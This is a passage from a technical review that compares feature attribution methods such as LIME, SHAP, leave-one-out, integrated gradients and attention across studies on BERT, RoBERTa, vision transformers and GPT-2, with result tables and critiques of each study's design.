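In Ying and colleagues' comparison on computer-generated scenes, keep-one-in came first, leave-one-out and attention did well, and SHAP and average effect came last. Studies on other models only partly test this ranking because they compare different sets of methods. The main comparisons on text and images omit keep-one-in, and the largest comparisons on text omit SHAP and attention. Several of the studies also introduce the method that they rank first.

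### BERT with a fixed compute budget

In 2021, Hase and colleagues tested search methods and feature scores on BERT classifiers, hiding words with an attention mask. For each dataset, they trained ten models in the ordinary way and ten with counterfactual training, and explained 500 texts. When a text came with a question, they left the question unmasked. LIME used 996 passes per explanation, and integrated gradients 498 steps.

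The table shows their results in percentage points, averaged over five datasets. Ordered search uses a quarter of its budget to run LIME, then tests sets of words in an order based on LIME's scores. Anchors looks for words that almost always preserve the prediction when the other words vary.

| Method | Sufficiency, standard models | Sufficiency, counterfactual training | Comprehensiveness, standard models | Comprehensiveness, counterfactual training |
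|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel local search | −7.2 | −4.6 | 58.9 | 44.7 |
| Random search | −5.6 | −1.4 | 50.7 | 36.8 |
| Ordered search | −5.2 | −1.5 | 50.4 | 38.7 |
| LIME | 0.1 | 1.0 | 51.1 | 39.2 |
| Anchors | 8.5 | 10.0 | 31.2 | 20.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 17.7 | 9.7 | 22.1 | 20.4 |
| Gradient saliency | 30.4 | 23.6 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

LIME beat integrated gradients on every dataset, on both scores and with both kinds of training. This may be because the baseline input for integrated gradients did not match the attention mask used in the test. A coarse approximation of the integral is unlikely to be the reason, since integrated gradients used more steps than usual.

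Random search had better sufficiency than LIME in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points, while LIME had better comprehensiveness in seven of ten, including all six on the three datasets with the longest documents. Random search may do well on sufficiency because many small sets of words can preserve a prediction, so random draws soon find one. It may do worse on comprehensiveness for long documents because removing all the evidence takes a particular combination of words, which random draws rarely find.

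Counterfactual training narrowed the differences between methods. Integrated gradients improved by 8 points on sufficiency while LIME hardly changed, so the gap between them fell from about 18 points to 9. On SNLI, Anchors had better sufficiency than LIME with standard models (11.9 compared with 20.0, where lower is better), but counterfactual training reversed the order (31.0 for Anchors and 27.1 for LIME). A ranking of methods on a standard model therefore may not hold for a model trained to handle masked text.

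Hase and colleagues computed gradient saliency by adding up each word's slopes instead of using their norm. Its poor result may be due more to this choice than to gradients in general.

For a set of very short film reviews, an exhaustive search over every possible choice of words found the best attainable scores. Parallel local search matched the best sufficiency and came within 0.01 points of the best comprehensiveness. LIME reached about 93 percent of the best comprehensiveness with both kinds of training. Part of its shortfall may come from having to use one ranking for every cut-off.

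The methods ranked in mostly the same order in two further checks. With counterfactually trained RoBERTa models on two datasets, parallel local search still came first on both scores, and LIME again beat random search on comprehensiveness for the dataset with long documents. Measuring changes in log-odds instead of probabilities did not change the order on the two datasets tested.

De Cao and colleagues object that search can miss inputs the model used. For example, if a model decides whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s, a search for a small set of digits that preserves the answer "more 8s" can return a single 8, even though the model counted every digit. Hase and colleagues reply that the search met its objective, and that anyone who dislikes the result should change the objective. In saying so, they concede that an explanation can score well on sufficiency without identifying everything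 the model used.

### RoBERTa models trained on masked text

Madsen and colleagues (2024) tested leave-one-out, which Hase and colleagues had not included. They applied masked fine-tuning to RoBERTa on 16 datasets, with five training runs per dataset, and compared leave-one-out with gradient methods and with Zhou and Shah's beam search.

The test masks 10 percent of the tokens at a time, recomputes the attribution scores after each step, and measures the model's task performance at each stage. A method's overall score is the area between its performance curve and the curve for random masking, so zero means no better than random. As with comprehensiveness, a method scores well if masking the words it ranks highest hurts performance. There is no companion test that keeps those words and masks the rest.

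Most methods were tested with two rankings. The signed ranking puts the strongest evidence for the class first and the strongest evidence against it last. The unsigned ranking ignores the sign, so strong evidence of either kind comes first. The table gives scores in percentage points for the smaller version of RoBERTa. MNLI and QNLI are datasets of sentence pairs, and Anemia contains medical records.

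| Method | SST-2 | BoolQ | MNLI | QNLI | Anemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 56.4 | 21.2 | 40.5 | 55.7 | n/a |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 26.3 | 34.7 | 46.1 | 63.3 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 9.6 | 18.5 | 24.4 | 62.0 |
| Leave-one-out, unsigned | 16.6 | 5.3 | 11.8 | 14.0 | 18.9 |
| Integrated gradients, unsigned | 13.7 | 3.0 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 20.0 |
| Gradient saliency (norm) | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.8 | 12.7 | 23.8 |
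| Gradient times input, unsigned | 7.1 | 1.7 | 5.7 | 8.8 | 16.6 |
| Gradient times input, signed | −3.7 | −1.3 | 0.6 | −3.7 | 9.7 |

Signed leave-one-out beat signed integrated gradients on 15 of the 16 datasets and practically tied on the last. Without the signs, leave-one-out lost most of its lead, and gradient saliency beat it on Anemia, a second set of medical records and long film reviews. Much of leave-one-out's advantage in this test therefore comes from separating supporting words from opposing ones. When only the supporting words are masked, the remaining words can push the model toward the wrong class, and accuracy can fall below that of a model that receives no input.

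Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that comparing signed with unsigned scores may be unfair for this reason. The difference also complicates comparisons between papers, because leave-one-out scored 51.6 or 16.6 on SST-2 depending on whether its scores were signed, and they note that papers often omit this detail.

Beam search beat signed leave-one-out on nine of 12 datasets and lost on BoolQ and two others. It was not run on the four datasets with long texts because it needs too much computation. The two methods are similar here because leave-one-out, with scores recomputed after each step, works like a greedy search that removes several words at a time.

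This may explain why leave-one-out did better here than in Zhou and Shah's experiment, where it fell slightly behind integrated gradients on comprehensiveness and well behind SHAP and LIME. They computed leave-one-out scores once, deleted words instead of masking them, and used a model without masked fine-tuning. Any of these differences could have affected the results, but neither study varies them separately.

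Multiplying the gradient by the input gave the worst results, and the signed version did worse than random masking on seven datasets. Madsen and colleagues find this surprising because integrated gradients use the same multiplication and do much better. They suggest that integrated gradients might improve without it. But the two methods compute gradients at different points, so the poor results could equally come from using the gradient at the original input, which is a weak guide to the effect of removing a whole word.

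Gradient saliency did clearly better than random masking on all 16 datasets. This version used the length of the gradient vector, which avoids the cancellation that can occur in Hase and colleagues' sum. The models' masked fine-tuning may also have helped. On SST-2, gradient saliency scored 40 percent as high as a ranking that removes all useful information at once, compared with 26 percent in an earlier experiment that retrained the model after each removal. Madsen and colleagues call this comparison imperfect because retraining can leak the correct label. They did not measure faithfulness on ordinarily trained models, where they consider the test invalid, so they have no direct evidence that masked fine-tuning makes a given method more faithful.

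### Vision transformers

Shapley values did far better on vision transformers than on Ying and colleagues' question-answering models. Covert and colleagues (2022) tested classifiers that split an image into 196 patches, and hid patches by masking the attention to them. Without extra training, masking worked reasonably well for up to a quarter of the patches, but predictions became unreliable when more were hidden. They therefore fine-tuned each classifier to reproduce its original predictions from partial images, and used the fine-tuned version in the tests.

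Sampling methods need many model runs when there are this many features. Kernel SHAP needed more than 100,000 per image to converge, and 1,000 runs would be enough for only five random orders of the patches. The paper's own method, ViT Shapley, uses a second transformer to predict the Shapley values in a single run, about as accurately as Kernel SHAP with 120,000 runs.

They used two versions of the perturbation curve. Insertion adds patches to an empty image, highest-ranked first, and averages the probability of the true class over the steps. A higher average is better, as in a test of sufficiency. Deletion removes patches in the same order, and a lower average is better. The table shows averages over 1,000 images. ImageNette contains ten ImageNet classes, and MURA contains X-rays of bones and joints.

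| Method | ImageNette insertion | ImageNette deletion | MURA insertion | MURA deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.971 | 0.307 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.957 | 0.573 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.969 | 0.917 | 0.926 | 0.694 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.967 | 0.930 | 0.897 | 0.796 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.900 | 0.551 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.962 | 0.793 | 0.890 | 0.592 |
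| Random scores | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.847 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.950 | 0.808 | 0.890 | 0.537 |
| Attention rollout | 0.938 | 0.880 | 0.845 | 0.692 |

ViT Shapley ranked first on both insertion and deletion scores for both datasets, and also ranked first on a third dataset of cats and dogs. The order of the other methods depends on the score. On ImageNette, leave-one-out ranked third on insertion but lowered the deletion score by only 0.034 compared with random attributions. Gradient saliency did no better than random on insertion but came close to attention on deletion.

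The ranking of attention and leave-one-out depended on the metric in the same way on the computer-generated scenes, where attention had better comprehensiveness and leave-one-out had better sufficiency. Redundancy could explain both results. Neighboring patches of one object carry similar evidence, as overlapping boxes do, so leave-one-out scores each of them low. Attention can give all the patches a high weight, which helps when the test has to remove every copy of the evidence. Neither study tests this explanation.

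The margin over random scores on insertion is small for every method because random scores already reach 0.951 on ImageNette, where the objects are large and a few patches usually reveal the class. Deletion separates the methods much more clearly.

RISE scores a patch by the average output over random masks that keep it. If the masks keep each patch with probability one half, this score equals the overall average output plus half of the patch's average effect, so with enough samples RISE and average effect rank the patches identically. RISE beat random scores by a wide margin on both tests and both datasets. Together with the result for ViT Shapley, this strengthens the suspicion that something went wrong when Ying and colleagues computed SHAP and average effect for visual question answering on CLEVR-XAI, where these methods had far fewer features to score.

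ViT Shapley has an advantage in these tests because it learned from the outputs of the same fine-tuned classifier, on the same kind of masked images, that the tests use. Covert and colleagues ran two tests that reduce this advantage. In one, they scored the methods with a separate classifier trained on partial images, and ViT Shapley still came first. In the other, they retrained the classifier on altered images, as in ROAR, and several other methods did better. They suspect that the positions of the removed patches revealed the class. When they withheld position information from the retrained model, ViT Shapley again produced the fastest drop in accuracy, at least when few patches were removed.

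Unlike attention, ViT Shapley, RISE and leave-one-out can score image patches for classes other than the true one. Inserting patches in the order given by ViT Shapley raised the average probability of these classes to 0.093, compared with 0.023 for RISE, 0.013 for leave-one-out and 0.005 for random scores.

A third score in their study should be interpreted with caution. It measures the correlation between the summed attributions of random sets of patches and the effect of those sets on the output. On ImageNette, attention rollout scored 0.704, almost as high as ViT Shapley at 0.711, although rollout did worse than random scores on insertion. This is probably because the sets vary in size. If no patch has a negative score, larger sets have higher totals, and they also tend to have larger effects, so even identical scores for all patches could produce a high correlation. For the wrong classes,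 the correlations of gradient saliency and RISE fell to −0.68, as one would expect if they mostly reflected the number of patches. However, set size does not explain ViT Shapley's score of 0.672 for those classes.

### Models with known answers

None of these tests compares an attribution with the correct one. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison using small neural networks written by hand, so that how each one works is known. Earlier benchmarks often derived the correct attribution from how the data had been generated, but a trained model may have learned a different rule from the data.

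Each network isolates one kind of behavior, like a unit test for software, and each exposes a problem that some methods can be expected to have:

- **A meaningful zero.** A heart rate of zero is strong evidence of a medical emergency, but it gets no credit with a baseline of zero, like the blood sugar in the earlier example.
- **Features that cancel.** A normal temperature suggests a lower risk, unless the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever. Hiding the temperature alone may then change nothing.
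- **A shared contribution.** Some features add the same amount to every class's logit, as in Srinivas and Fleuret's example, so a method that explains a logit gives them undeserved credit.
- **A sudden change in slope.** A function that stays at zero until its input passes 100 and then rises has a slope of 0 just below that point and 1 just above it.
- **Logical rules.** In an AND rule the features are partners, and in an OR rule they are substitutes.

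For many of the networks, the benchmark measures the squared difference between a method's scores and the expected ones. Even for a handwritten network, some expected scores are open to dispute. When both inputs to an OR rule are true, as with A and B in the three-feature model, one could expect each input to score zero or to receive half the credit. Whoever writes the expected scores has to choose a convention, and methods that follow the same one will do best.

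Lee and colleagues present the benchmark as a way to find the conditions under which a method fails, and leave the reasons for later research. The benchmark uses synthetic data, so a method's results on it do not predict its rank on real text. The benchmark is better suited to catching mistakes. When Lee and colleagues ran common attribution methods through it, they found a discrepancy in how a popular library had implemented one of them. A similar check on Ying and colleagues' SHAP code would take little time, since the three-feature model f alone would reveal masks matched with the wrong outputs.

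### Large language models

Prompts contain many more features to score, and the comparisons on them rank only some of the methods. The results of Cohen-Wang and colleagues and of Jantsch and colleagues, described earlier, agree with those on vision transformers in that the best methods relied on masks, and rollout did worse than simpler uses of attention.

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) examined whether attribution methods identify the right features inside GPT-2 Small, an old language model with 124 million parameters. The model's internal vectors are hard to interpret directly, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few of 32,768 learned directions. These directions, called features, often correspond to recognizable concepts.

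Their experiment on film reviews has five steps:

1. Run GPT-2 on a review and record how active each feature is in layer 7 at the last token.
2. Train a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict the review's sentiment from these activities.
3. Use SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to explain the probe's output. The last of these multiplies each slope by the feature's difference from a baseline value.
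4. Change one feature inside GPT-2 and measure how this shifts the model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.
5. Check whether the attribution scores predict these shifts.

The classifiers were a linear probe, which classified 76.1 percent of reviews correctly, and a small neural network, which classified 73.5 percent correctly. Step 4 either set a feature to zero or raised it by a chosen amount. The table gives results for 116 features, each raised at the last token. "Size" is the rank correlation between the size of a feature's score and the size of its effect, and "direction" also takes the signs into account.

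| Method | Size, linear probe | Direction, linear probe | Size, neural probe | Direction, neural probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.256 | −0.054 | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Gradient times input | 0.256 | −0.054 | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Weights of the probe | 0.096 | 0.410 | −0.011 | n/a |

For the neural probe, the three attribution methods agreed with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, well above their agreement with the measured effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed rightly conclude that agreement between methods is no evidence that they are correct. This also applies to studies that use one attribution method to validate another. With 116 features, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.09, so the table cannot be used to rank the three methods. The correlations for size with SHAP and integrated gradients remained significant after correction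 for multiple tests, as did the direction of the linear probe's weights. But when Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the experiment with random samples of 20 features, no correlation remained significant after correction across all the samples.

The low correlations may come from the probe rather than from SHAP, because SHAP explained the probe while the experiment measured GPT-2. For a linear probe, the SHAP values are exact and the other two methods give identical numbers, so all three are correct about the probe. But the probe may have found signs of sentiment that GPT-2 does not use to choose between the two words. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because people care about the language model. It tests training and explaining the probe together, so it cannot separate the errors of the two steps.

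The failure on direction has a more specific likely cause. For the linear probe, a feature's overall score is

weight × (average activity in the tested reviews − average activity in the background reviews)

The tested and background reviews come from the same dataset, so the difference in a feature's average activity between them should be close to zero, and its sign depends largely on which 100 background reviews the researchers drew. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and an average activity of 0.28 in the tested reviews and 0.30 in the background. Its average score is −0.04, even though more of the feature raises the probe's output. Averaging signed scores over a dataset therefore removes most of the information about direction, which the probe's weights retain. The other methods use the same background reviews, so the same sampling error affects them all and may account for some of their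 agreement.

Scores for individual reviews avoid the problem, because a review's activity can differ a lot from the average. A second experiment, on 100 reviews, set features to zero and compared each review's own SHAP scores with the overall scores. Among features active in the review, the correlation for the direction of the effect was 0.144 with the review's own scores and −0.311 with the overall scores for the linear probe, and 0.094 and −0.438 for the neural probe. The individual scores did clearly better, mostly because the overall scores pointed the wrong way. For the size of the effect, the overall scores did better with the neural probe (0.371 compared with 0.077), and the difference for the linear probe was not significant.

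They also tested sentences with known changes, either deleting the only word that expressed sentiment or adding a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence. They then measured how well SHAP scores identified the features whose activity had changed, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores reached 0.792 for additions but only 0.520 for deletions. Yet deletions usually did affect the model's output, shifting GPT-2's preference between the two words in the expected direction in 77 percent of cases.

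Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect. They infer that attributions show the presence of an influence more reliably than its absence. Part of this asymmetry is inherent in attribution, which divides credit among the features present, and a deleted word may leave no feature to score. All the results come from one small model, one layer and one task.

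### The order of methods across the studies

The table covers the methods that recur across studies. In it, ">" means "did better than" and "≈" means the difference is small or uncertain. The replacement rule matters as much as the model when comparing rows.

| Study | Model and features | How the test hides features | Order on comprehensiveness or a similar score | Order on sufficiency or a similar score | Own method first? |
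|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Shah | RoBERTa, words of film reviews | Deletion | Beam search > LIME > SHAP > integrated gradients > leave-one-out > gradient | Beam search > LIME ≈ SHAP > leave-one-out > integrated gradients > gradient | Yes |
| Hase and colleagues | BERT with counterfactual training, tokens | Attention mask | Local search > LIME > random search > integrated gradients > gradient | Local search > random search > LIME > integrated gradients > gradient | Yes |
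| Madsen and colleagues | RoBERTa with masked fine-tuning, tokens | Mask token, with new scores after every 10 percent | Beam search > signed leave-one-out > signed integrated gradients > gradient | n/a | No |
| Ying and colleagues, CLEVR-XAI | UpDn with masked training, 15 objects | Vector of negative ones | Keep-one-in > attention > leave-one-out > gradient ≈ expected gradients > SHAP ≈ average effect | Keep-one-in ≈ leave-one-out > attention > expected gradients > gradient > SHAP ≈ average effect | No |
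| Covert and colleagues, ImageNette | Vision transformer with masked fine-tuning, 196 patches | Attention mask | Learned Shapley values > attention ≈ gradient > RISE > leave-one-out ≈ integrated gradients | Learned Shapley values > RISE > leave-one-out ≈ integrated gradients > attention > gradient | Yes |
| Cohen-Wang and colleagues | Three language models, passages of a prompt | Removal of passages | Learned attention ≈ regression on many masks > average attention and gradient | n/a | Tied |
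| Xie and Al-Moubayed | GPT-2 Small, 116 internal features | Change in one feature's activity | SHAP ≈ integrated gradients ≈ gradient times input > probe weights, for size of effect | n/a | No |
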